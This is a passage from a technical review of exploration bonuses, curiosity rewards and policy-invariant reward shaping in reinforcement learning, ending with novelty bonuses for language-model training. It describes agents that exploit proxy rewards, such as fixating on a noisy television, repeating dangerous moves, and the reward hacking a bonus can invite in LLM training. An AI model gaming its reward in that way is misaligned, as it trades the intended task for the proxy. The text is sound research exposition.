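The bonus never vanishes in this proof. On known pairs it stays at β/√m, which can add at most β/(√m(1 − γ)) to any value. Strehl and Littman choose m large enough to keep this addition below a quarter of ε. The proof therefore guarantees approximate optimality. The bonus must still decay, but only until it is small compared with the error the designer will tolerate.

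The bound is too loose to forecast training time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which is 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for a maze with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. It is valuable because it rules out the exponential search times that undirected exploration can need. It also does not limit when the bad steps happen, since an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment and will make new mistakes when it gets there. And because the theorem compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, it does not count the lasting loss of reward from an irreversible mistake. If the charging robot drives down a flight of stairs while exploring, it is from then on compared only with the best policy available at the bottom.

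### A bonus that shrinks faster

MBIE-EB explores very thoroughly, and much of that exploration may never pay for itself. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed a bonus that fades sooner:

F(s, a) = β / (1 + n(s, a))

In the two-arm example with β = 1, the agent would pull the worse arm only 4 times, losing 0.8 in reward instead of 5.

Their agent is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates this distribution after every step. The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations, which n includes. In principle, such an agent could compute the policy with the highest expected reward over the next H steps, accounting for what it might learn along the way. Finding this Bayes-optimal policy requires far too much computation except in very simple cases. Kolter and Ng proved that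 with β = 2H², an agent using their simple bonus has an expected reward within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy's on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The comparable bound for PAC-MDP algorithms is larger by a factor of |S|/ε.

The improvement comes from an easier benchmark. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward within its horizon, so it may leave a better option undiscovered. Kolter and Ng showed that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is a task in which the agent has a more than 15% chance of remaining short of the optimum by a fixed amount for ever.

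The proof needs only two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing, and the other gives a known reward slightly below 0.75. Suppose the known reward is 0.73 and the agent has pulled the random arm 100 times. Its average is then typically off by about 0.043, so with moderately bad luck the agent sees an average of 0.707. A bonus of 1/(1 + n) raises this to only 0.717, so the agent switches to the known arm and never collects the evidence that would correct its mistake. A bonus of 1/√n would have raised the score to 0.807 and kept the agent pulling the random arm. A bonus can therefore also decay too fast, and 1/√n is the fastest-decaying power of n that doesn't shrink faster than the typical error in the average.

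Kolter and Ng compared the two bonuses over 500 trials on a chain of five states, where each action had the opposite of its intended effect 20% of the time. The algorithm with the faster-fading bonus earned more reward, and the risk of settling on a worse policy was not a serious problem. Both algorithms did best with β at about 2.5, whereas the theoretical value for the Bayesian bonus was 72. For MBIE-EB on the 100-state maze above, the theoretical β would be more than 400 times the largest possible reward. Practitioners therefore tune β by experiment, so the proof no longer strictly applies.

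### Counting states that never repeat

Counts are useless if the agent never sees the same state twice. In a video game, where the state is an image of the screen, almost every count is zero, even for screens that differ from a familiar one by a few pixels. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count derived from a density model, which is trained on the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen.

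Let ρ be the probability the model assigns to a screen x, and let ρ' be the probability it would assign to x after training on x once more. If the model worked by counting, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ screens in total, these would be

ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ' = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ') / (ρ' − ρ)

If a screen has appeared twice among 100, ρ is 0.0200, ρ' is 0.0297, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of 2. If one more sighting raised the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196. A screen therefore counts as familiar when the model has little left to learn about it, even if that exact arrangement of pixels has never occurred before.

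Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but β can compensate for this.

For the pseudo-count to keep pace with the real count, however, each new observation must change the density model by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. Suppose that a model instead moves a constant 0.1% of the way towards each new screen. The pseudo-count for a screen that makes up 1% of the agent's experience then levels off at about 10, however often the screen appears. The bonus never drops below about a third of β, so the agent has a permanent incentive like the fixed bonus on arm B. In a small task with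 exact counts, pseudo-counts equal real counts, so Strehl and Littman's guarantee applies. Bellemare and colleagues expected similar results for large tasks but did not prove any.

Their experiments used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is at most 0.5. The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose first level has 24 trap-filled rooms and very few rewards. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. With the bonus, a DQN agent learned to find its way through 15 of the rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, higher than any previously reported result. The bonus also helped a different learning algorithm, A3C, on a wider set of 60 games, reducing the number on which it failed to do clearly better than random play from 15 to 10.

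### One game and the other fifty-nine

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for exploration methods, and researchers reported ever higher scores on it. But they often changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the bonus together, which made it hard to tell what the bonus had contributed. To isolate the bonus's effect, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested four bonuses on the same agent, an improved version of DQN called Rainbow. Two bonuses used pseudo-counts from different density models, and two rewarded the agent for errors in its own predictions. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration with no bonus. They trained each agent for 200 million frames and averaged the results over five runs.

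The bonuses had been tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where three of the four averaged close to 5,000 points while the ε-greedy agent made little progress. The newer bonuses did no better than the pseudo-counts from 2016. On six other games classed as hard to explore, the bonuses showed no visible difference from ε-greedy, except on *Gravitar*, where ε-greedy was clearly better. On the standard set of training games, most of them easy to explore, one of the pseudo-count bonuses did worse than ε-greedy on every game but *Seaquest*. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others.

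Taïga and colleagues then retuned two of the bonuses on five different games, which improved the results on those games but not on other easy ones. They also extended training on the hard games to a billion frames, but this did not help. The method that improved most consistently on ε-greedy uses no bonus and instead adds learned random noise to the weights of the agent's network. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), suggested that this is because an agent that explores through noise still optimises the true reward, whereas a bonus replaces it with a proxy.

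The experiment is a fair test of the bonuses in isolation, but it omits techniques that their inventors had combined with them, some of which were critical to the original scores. It also shows how much a bonus's value depends on the learner. The six games were considered hard because an ordinary DQN agent with ε-greedy exploration could not master them. Rainbow often could, which left less room for a bonus to improve performance.

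The decay of the bonus protects MBIE-EB because the algorithm solves its whole model again whenever the model changes, so its values always reflect the current bonuses. The decay doesn't protect these agents, because their deep networks adjust slowly. Bellemare and colleagues had already noted that DQN learns much more slowly than their density model, so an agent may still be acting on a bonus that has mostly disappeared. In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between how fast a shaping reward changes and how stable the learner remains as an unresolved problem.

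Novelty is also only a rough guide to what is worth knowing. *BAMDP Shaping* defines the value of information as the extra return an ideal learner could expect from a state because of what it has already seen. Count bonuses serve as a signal of this value. Ruling out part of a maze is valuable even if the agent finds no reward there, because it leaves less to search. A count bonus rewards this, but it also rewards seeing a new pattern of pixels that has no bearing on the score. The same paper shows that designers can turn counts into a potential over the agent's history, so that the bonus telescopes.

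### Exploring only where it could pay

MBIE-EB has to try everything often enough to be sure, which is wasteful if the designer already has a rough idea of where the reward is. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* shows how such knowledge can reduce the search. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that also plans with a learned model and a count bonus, in runs of a fixed length H. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return from each state, together with a factor c that says how far off it may be:

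Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ c Ṽ(s)

The modified algorithm makes the bonus roughly proportional to Ṽ/√n, so that states with low estimated value attract less exploration. It also caps the value it assigns to any state s at cṼ(s).

The cap lets the agent skip whole regions. Suppose the agent starts at a fork in a maze, the best return from there is 10, and Ṽ is 6 for the first cell on the wrong side. If c = 1.5, that side can be worth at most 9. Once the agent has tried the wrong turn often enough to know where it leads, the turn's score drops below 10 and the agent stops taking it. After that, it never visits the cells beyond. With c = 2, the cap would be 12, which is too high to rule out the wrong side. The agent gives up such a turn after at most of the order of (cṼ_max/Δ)² tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest estimate and Δ is the amount by which the cap falls short of the best return. This has the same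 form as the (β/g)² pulls in the two-arm example.

The theorem bounds regret, the total return lost over T runs compared with optimal play. For ordinary UCBVI, the main term of the bound grows with the square root of the product of T and the number of states. For the shaped version, this term counts only the states that the estimate could not rule out, and the often smaller cṼ_max replaces one factor of H. The regret from learning that the other states are useless grows only logarithmically with T. Although the shaping is not potential-based, the agent's average loss per run goes to zero because the bonus still shrinks as 1/√n and the values remain optimistic.

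Experiments on small mazes agreed with this account. With c at 1.5 and 1.9, the algorithm that used both changes had the lowest regret, and the cap contributed more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, because it could rule out the other half. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration led towards the goal. The value estimates were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, so the tests assume that the designer already knows much about the solution.

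The saving also depends on the ceiling being correct. If cṼ(s) is too low for a state on the best route, the agent may abandon that route permanently. A cautious designer can choose a large c, but the ceiling then rules out less. The paper also tests an algorithm that chooses among several values of c during training, based on the return each produces. It did about as well as an agent given the right value in advance, though its performance declined as the estimates became less accurate.

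## Curiosity: rewards for surprise, learning and control

A visit count is a poor guide to how much an agent still has to learn about a place. The agent may understand a corridor after one visit but still not understand a crowd after a thousand. Curiosity rewards come closer to measuring what is left to learn, because they depend on a model that the agent trains to predict its own experience. In their usual forms, these rewards are not potential-based, so they can change the optimal policy. Most of them also change during training as the model improves.

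### Five rewards under one name

Papers on curiosity and intrinsic motivation use at least five different quantities, which send an agent to quite different places.

Prediction-error methods reward the agent for transitions its model predicts badly. The reward can be the surprisal, −log p(s' | s, a), where p(s' | s, a) is the probability the model gave to the state that came next. The surprisal is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. Many programs instead use the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states. With either reward, the agent learns to favor transitions its model predicts badly over those it predicts well.

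Information gain pays for a change in the agent's beliefs. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, keep a probability distribution over the parameters θ of the agent's model and reward

F = D_KL[ p(θ | h, a, s') ‖ p(θ | h) ]

where h is the agent's history before the step. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones, and it is zero if the observation left them unchanged. Exact updating is impossible for a neural network, so VIME gives each weight its own normal distribution and approximates the change. Its test tasks involved continuous movement, where counting is hopeless: even a coarse table for a simulated two-legged walker would need 10²⁶ entries. On several tasks with sparse rewards, VIME clearly outperformed agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements, which almost never reached the goal.

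Learning-progress methods reward an agent for improving its model's predictions. The reward is the model's error before it trains on new experience minus its error afterwards. Information gain is similar, but it measures how much the model's beliefs change, and they can change without improving its predictions.

Empowerment measures control. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define it as the mutual information between an agent's past actions and its future states, which is the amount that the actions reveal about where the agent ends up. For a single step from state s, the usual formula is

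E(s) = max I(A; S' | s)

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A. The agent seeks states from which its actions lead reliably to many different outcomes, and avoids dead ends. If the environment's rules are fixed, E depends only on the state, so a designer could use it as a potential. As a direct reward, it pays the charging robot to linger in an open hall and gives it less at a charger in a cramped corner.

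Surprise minimisation rewards the agent for staying in familiar states. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) use the reward F = log p(s'), where p is a model of the states the agent has visited so far in the current run.

To see how these rewards differ, suppose a robot stands in front of a panel with four buttons. It knows that each button always lights the same lamp, but not which of the four lamps it will be. Elsewhere there is a television that shows one of 16 pictures at random whichever button the robot presses, and a sealed dark room where nothing ever changes. With natural logarithms, the rewards per step are:

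| Reward | Panel, first press | Panel, once mastered | Television, after long study | Dark room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.39 | 0 | 2.77 | 0 |
| Information gain | 1.39 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 1.39 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Surprise minimisation | −1.39 | 0 if it repeats one button | −2.77 | 0 |

On the first press, four of the five rewards agree. Once the robot has mastered the panel, only empowerment still rewards it for staying there. Under prediction error, the television gives the highest reward, because even a perfect model cannot predict the next picture. Under information gain, the television's reward falls towards zero. While the robot is still estimating how often each picture appears, the n-th picture gives a reward of about 7.5/n for large n. Kolter and Ng's bonus decays at the same rate and can fade before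 the agent has corrected a wrong estimate from unlucky early samples, so information gain may have the same weakness.

*BAMDP Shaping* groups intrinsic rewards by the misjudgement they correct. Rewards for prediction error and information gain help agents that would otherwise place no value on knowledge, rewards for minimising surprise help agents that overrate risky states, and rewards for empowerment do some of both.

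### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

An agent that predicts raw images will find almost anything surprising. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, so the prediction error stays high even though the leaves are irrelevant to the agent's task.

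Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, makes its predictions in a space of learned features φ(s). An inverse model looks at the features of two successive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. A forward model takes the features of the current state and the action, and predicts the features of the next state. The reward is the forward model's error:

F = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖²

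Here φ̂(s') is the prediction and η sets the scale. The features come from training the inverse model to predict the action. Leaves do not help with this, so training does not favor encoding them, and the forward model never has to predict them.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, those with the module learned to reach it every time, while the same agents without the module never did. VIME, running on a different learning algorithm, averaged 46%. From 350 steps away, agents with the module succeeded in two thirds of the runs, and those with a version that predicted pixels failed in all of them. When white noise covered 40% of the screen, agents with the module still solved the 270-step task perfectly, but those with the pixel version, which had solved it without the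 noise, struggled.

In the same paper, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* on curiosity alone. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way, because dying would have kept it from seeing anything new. When they moved this agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. Further training on curiosity reduced this to 97. The agent could not get past a certain point and had already learned to predict everything up to there, so it received almost no reward and its skills decayed. A vanishing bonus is harmless when a task reward takes over, but this agent had no task reward.

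In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment without task rewards in 54 environments. Using ICM's features, their agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers attribute this partly to game design, since designers tend to put new sights where the player makes progress, and losing a life sends the player back to a familiar start. In a few games, curious agents did worse than random ones, so the result is probably better evidence about commercial games than about tasks in general.

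The study also found that learned features were barely necessary for playing the training games. Agents using features from a network with random weights outperformed random play in 70% of the Atari games, but learned features transferred better to new Mario levels.

### Random network distillation

A follow-up by some of the same researchers took the random network further. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) dropped the prediction of the next state altogether. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and turns each image into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ trains on the images the agent has seen, learning to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error on the new image:

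F = ‖f̂(s') − f(s')‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless, but the predictor's error is still useful because neural networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on. A large error therefore indicates an unfamiliar image. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor trained mostly on zeros, and its error on another digit fell steadily as the training data included more examples of that digit.

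The paper lists four reasons why a prediction may be wrong: too little data, a random outcome, a model too simple for the problem, and training that has not found the best fit. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. RND avoids errors from random outcomes because the target always gives the same answer for the same image. It can also avoid errors from too simple a model, because the predictor can be made large enough to represent the target exactly.

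RND also estimates the value of the two rewards separately. Since a return is a sum of rewards, the total value splits into V = V_E + V_I, where V_E predicts future task rewards and V_I predicts future bonuses. The two parts can have different discount factors (0.999 for V_E and 0.99 for V_I in the best agents) and can treat the end of a game differently. If future bonuses counted as zero after death, the agent would avoid dangerous jumps towards unexplored rooms. RND therefore lets V_I continue into the next game, so that dying loses the agent only the time it takes to get back. V_E has to stop at death because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat. In the experiments, agents found more rooms when the bonuses continued across games, but splitting the value estimate did not help by itself.

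On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for human players. The same learner scored 2,497 without a bonus and 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. RND also raised scores on *Venture* and *Private Eye*, but made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris* and found no reward in *Pitfall!*. In 2018 its scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Venture* and *Gravitar* were records for agents trained without human demonstrations, although on *Gravitar* the learner without a bonus also beat the previous best. Taïga and colleagues later compared bonuses on a common learner and found that prediction-error bonuses did no better than the older pseudo-counts, so much of the gain may have come from the rest of the system and the nearly two billion frames of training.

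RND divides its bonus by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary, and VIME similarly divides by the typical size of recent information gains. This makes one setting usable across many tasks, but it also sustains a bonus that would otherwise fade. The scaling therefore weakens RND's guarantee, because recovery in the limit requires the bonus to vanish as the predictor learns.

### When a television beats the task

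The standard objection to rewarding prediction error is the noisy television, a source of endless randomness that holds the agent's attention forever. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model has an expected surprisal equal to the entropy of the next state, a measure of its randomness. Comparing this entropy with the task's reward shows when the agent gets more reward from watching than from doing the task.

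Suppose the charging robot is 20 steps from its charger, which is worth 1 and ends the run. The way there is fully predictable. Beside the robot is the television with 16 equally likely pictures, whose entropy is 2.77. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of β on the curiosity reward,

charging is worth 0.99¹⁹ = 0.83

watching for ever is worth 2.77β / (1 − 0.99) = 277β

The optimal policy is to watch the television whenever β is above 0.003. If the charger is 300 steps away, charging is worth only 0.05 and the threshold drops to 0.00018. Distant rewards are the main reason for adding curiosity, but they are also the rewards that the television most easily outweighs. Letting the robot start again after each charge helps somewhat, because charging every 20 steps is worth 4.54, which raises the threshold for the nearer charger to 0.016.

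The problem is therefore in the final optimum. More training makes it worse, since a better learner will find the television's value more reliably. Information gain does not have this problem. With β = 0.01, watching forever is worth 2.77 under prediction error. Under information gain, it is worth less than 0.01 once the robot has seen 1,000 pictures, so the robot leaves to charge.

Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. ICM's features did not filter out the channel changes because the agent's own action caused them. Learning slowed drastically with both learned and random features, although some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

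Randomness can also come from the controls. In the RND experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state learned to move back and forth across the boundary between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a single repeated action determined which room it ended up in. RND avoids this because both rooms soon become familiar.

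RND works with a television that repeats 16 pictures, but not with one that never shows the same picture twice. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, built a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step. An RND agent learned to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the run, but it had no need to explore, since stepping back and forth between two cells produced endless new images. An agent whose novelty measure used ICM-style features explored each new maze systematically, because those features ignored the colours, which its actions did not affect.

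The obvious remedy is to reward learning, since noise teaches the agent nothing. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one, Learning Progress Monitoring, based on evidence that people track their own progress when they explore. The paper still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. Even a perfect measure of progress would not ensure that the agent learns what its task requires. A television that showed a different documentary every day would offer steady learning progress without helping the robot charge. *BAMDP Shaping* instead turns prediction error into a potential over the agent's history, which limits how much reward the agent can get from watching.

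### Dancing with skulls

Once RND agents had collected all the task rewards they could reliably reach, they often began repeating dangerous moves. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations remain rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to get into and survive, so the predictor's error on them stays high.

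The predictor can learn to predict a skull, unlike the pictures on a random television. If training continued long enough and the bonus faded, the dance would no longer bring reward. The problem therefore lies mainly in the course of learning, but it remains a problem if training ends while the agent is still dancing.

One remedy is to train a second policy that ignores the bonus. *Never Give Up*, or NGU, does this on a larger scale. Its bonus combines novelty within the current game with novelty over the whole of training:

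F = F_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor is a pseudo-count bonus of about 1/√n, where n reflects how many similar states the agent has visited in the current game. NGU clears its memory of these states at the start of every game. The factor α comes from RND and is large for states the agent has not seen in any game. Because α cannot reduce the multiplier below 1, a state the agent has seen a thousand times still earns a bonus on its first visit in each game.

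A bonus that never fades keeps distorting the policy trained on it. With a single policy, NGU averaged −9.4 points at *Pong*, while the same learner without a bonus scored 20.9. The full version trains 32 policies in one network, with bonus weights from 0 to 0.3, and Badia and colleagues judge it by the policy with weight 0, which scored 19.6 at *Pong*. NGU was also the first algorithm to score above zero on *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, averaging 8,400 points. A single-policy version scored 15,200 there without the RND factor and 9,400 with it. One explanation Badia and colleagues suggest is that *Pitfall!* has many dangers and RND draws the agent toward them.

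The weight-0 policy optimizes only the task reward, so no bonus can change its optimum. The bonus can still interfere with learning because all the policies share a network. On *Breakout*, the full NGU agent scored 533, while the same learner without the bonus scored 838.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, isolated this problem in a small test. An agent starts in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares and earns 1 for stepping on a coin, which also ends the run. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin. With the bonus included, the best policy avoids the coin so that it can visit every other square. NGU's network struggled to represent both, and its task policy got worse as the designers increased the bonus. Agent57 uses separate networks for the two kinds of value:

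Q = Q_E + β Q_I

Separate networks let the task policy work with a much wider range of bonuses. In *Surround*, where trapping the opponent cuts exploration short, NGU had played no better than a random policy. Using separate networks brought the score close to the maximum.

Agent57 also chooses how much to explore. Before each game, it uses a bandit algorithm to pick one of 32 combinations of β and discount factor, based on the task reward each has recently earned. On some games it began with strongly exploratory policies and later moved to less exploratory ones, while on others it kept the same setting throughout. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set, compared with 51 for NGU. Agent57 passed the benchmark on the last game, *Skiing*, only after 78 billion frames.

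### Staring at a wall

An agent that minimises surprise is not drawn to televisions or skulls, but in a predictable place it may have no incentive to move. Suppose the robot must cross 20 unfamiliar cells, each with a surprisal of 3, to reach the charger. At a weight of 0.1, the walk incurs a penalty of 6 before discounting, while the charger gives a reward of only 1. Staying still incurs almost no penalty, so the optimal policy is to stay, and more training cannot fix this, as with the television.

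Berseth and colleagues designed surprise minimisation for a different kind of environment, in which disorder arises by itself and keeping things predictable takes skill. They argue that many real settings are like this. In *Tetris*, pieces pile up into new arrangements unless the player clears rows. With no reward from the game, their agent learned to play almost perfectly, without losing. ICM and RND agents built more and more varied piles, and their scores fell during training. Surprise minimisers also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooter *Doom* and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a pedestal. When the surprise-minimising reward was added to a task reward for walking, the humanoid learned faster and fell less often.

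They also propose telling the two kinds of environment apart by comparing the variety of states an agent meets under random play, under RND and under surprise minimisation. If random play produces almost as much variety as RND, and surprise minimisation produces much less, the environment is unstable and the agent can reduce that instability. Most of the Atari games they checked did not clearly fit this pattern.

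Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, tried to remove the incentive to hide. Their test environment had an empty dark room and a busy room with two moving particles, which the agent could stop by tagging them. An agent that minimised surprise in what it saw often hid in the dark room. Their agent keeps beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts it cannot see, and minimises the entropy of those beliefs over the entire run, so a particle moving unseen in the other room still counts against it. This agent found the particles and stopped them. A third agent, rewarded only for gaining information about the particles, found and watched them but did not stop them.

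This moves the optimum away from the dark room, but only if the agent's model includes the particles. An agent that has never observed them has no uncertainty about them to reduce, so sitting still is best again. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a separate exploration policy that seeks out whatever the model does not yet predict well. The new optimum may also not be what a designer wants, since an agent that prefers an unchanging world might stop things that ought to move.

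### Losing track of promising areas

Curious agents can also fail when the bonus is in the right place. For example, two long corridors may lead away from the robot's starting point. The robot explores the first half of the left corridor, using up the bonus there, and then happens to enter the right corridor. Because that corridor is new, the robot explores all of it. The second half of the left corridor still carries a bonus, but the stretch leading to it does not, so no trail of bonuses leads the robot back. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls this problem detachment.

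The problem here comes entirely from how the agent learns. A planner like Strehl and Littman's MBIE-EB would not lose track of the left corridor, because it uses its model to carry the distant bonus back to the starting point. A deep network has to retain the value it learned for the area, and *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes detachment to the network's tendency to forget values it has not recently trained on. According to *First return, then explore* (2020), letting the bonus grow back does not solve the problem, because the agent may then repeat the same cycle many times.

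Go-Explore keeps an archive of the interestingly different states it has reached and how to get to them. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. This prevents derailment, the paper's term for random exploratory moves knocking the agent off a difficult route before it reaches the frontier. The archive changes which experience the agent collects but adds nothing to the reward, so it cannot change which policy is optimal.

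*First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) tested the last part of this procedure, exploring after reaching the chosen state, by switching it on and off within the same algorithm. In small grid mazes and simulated robot tasks, agents that kept exploring found more varied states and performed better. NGU addresses detachment through the reward instead. Its episodic memory starts empty in every game, so the agent is rewarded again each time for crossing the familiar stretch of the left corridor. On *Pitfall!*, the full agent learned to cross 14 rooms before it received its first task reward.

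### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied many of these ideas to language models. Usually, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a problem, and a program checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that exploration is hard in this set-up because the intermediate steps receive no reward, so the model must first produce a long, coherent and rare chain of reasoning by chance before it can learn anything.

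The proposals differ mainly in what they count as new. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) surveys them. The most common is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of words uncertain. Others give a bonus for rarely tried final answers, like the slot-machine scores for rarely pulled arms. Still others apply RND to whole attempts. CDE, which *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes, rewards attempts to which the model assigns low probability and those on which several value estimates disagree. *ExTra* (2026) converts each chain of reasoning into a vector representing its meaning, and rewards distance between vectors. This requires no extra training, but two chains can differ in meaning without either being useful.

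A novelty bonus is not always needed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two versions of an agent that looks up paragraphs to answer questions. Both earned 1 for a correct answer, and one earned an extra 0.1 if it had retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities. The comparison is not quite fair, because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of its 1,000 steps. Still, the paper plausibly explains the result by noting that the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem, which left little variety to encourage. A game-playing agent, by contrast, starts out pressing buttons at random.

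*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), which studies how reasoning learned on puzzles transfers to mathematics, gives a novelty bonus only to correct answers. It scores each correct attempt by how improbable its most surprising words are under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, relative to the other correct attempts at the same problem. In small pilot runs, an ordinary entropy bonus did equally well but was less stable, and two variants that built entropy into the learning signal differently ended up below the baseline.

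Restricting the bonus to correct answers removes the crudest kind of reward hacking, but it does not guarantee policy invariance. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a model can solve a problem by a standard method that always works or by an unusual one that works 90% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.3 when it does. The expected reward is 1 for the standard method and 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 for the unusual one, so the optimal policy uses the unusual method and gets 10% fewer correct answers. The bonus does not shrink as the model repeats the unusual method, because the frozen copy used to compute it never learns.

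*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) introduces ExpDis, a method that separates exploration from the final "student" model. This keeps the bonus away from the student, much as NGU evaluates a policy with no bonus. The bonus is RND applied to the language model's internal activations, with a small predictor and a frozen random target for each layer. In tests on three models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the student outperformed the original model even when the weight on novelty was very large. This shows that the separation makes the method tolerant of a badly chosen weight, but does not show that it beats ordinary training. Some of the mathematics tests were also too easy to distinguish between the methods. All three models were already close to the maximum on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

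## Correcting intrinsic rewards so that the best policy survives

Keeping a novelty or curiosity bonus small limits the damage it can do. Researchers have also proposed several general methods for modifying any extra reward so that the best policy stays the same. The simplest requires only a schedule for removing the extra reward. Others require episodes that end, and the most flexible requires accurate estimates of the values the agent is still trying to learn.

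### Turning advice into a potential

An expert watching a robot may know which actions are good without being able to assign a number to every state, so advice often takes the form of a reward for actions. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) set out to convert such a reward into a potential.

Using the expert's advice itself as the potential discourages the recommended action. Suppose the expert gives that action a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. Without discounting, the shaping reward is the next potential minus the current one, so the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for taking the recommended action.

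Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore let the agent learn the potential. Write R†(s, a) for the advice. Alongside its Q-function for the task, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a), whose reward is −R†. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the agent's next action and each potential is the estimate at that moment. Once Φ has settled, it equals its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so on average Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s', a'). Rearranging this gives F = R†(s, a) on average. The agent receives the expert's reward in the form of a potential difference.

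Because this potential depends on the action, the shaping lowers the value of each action a by its own amount, Φ(s, a), which the agent has to add back before comparing actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent should add back the potential's initial value, so it can skip this step if the potential starts at zero. They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice of +1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the advice directly fell into a loop of collecting it and got worse as training went on. Agents that received the converted advice learned faster than agents without advice.

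However, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the argument about the initial value is wrong, because it holds only for the first state and action the agent visits. From any later step t, the telescoping sum leaves −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time, and this term soon moves away from zero.

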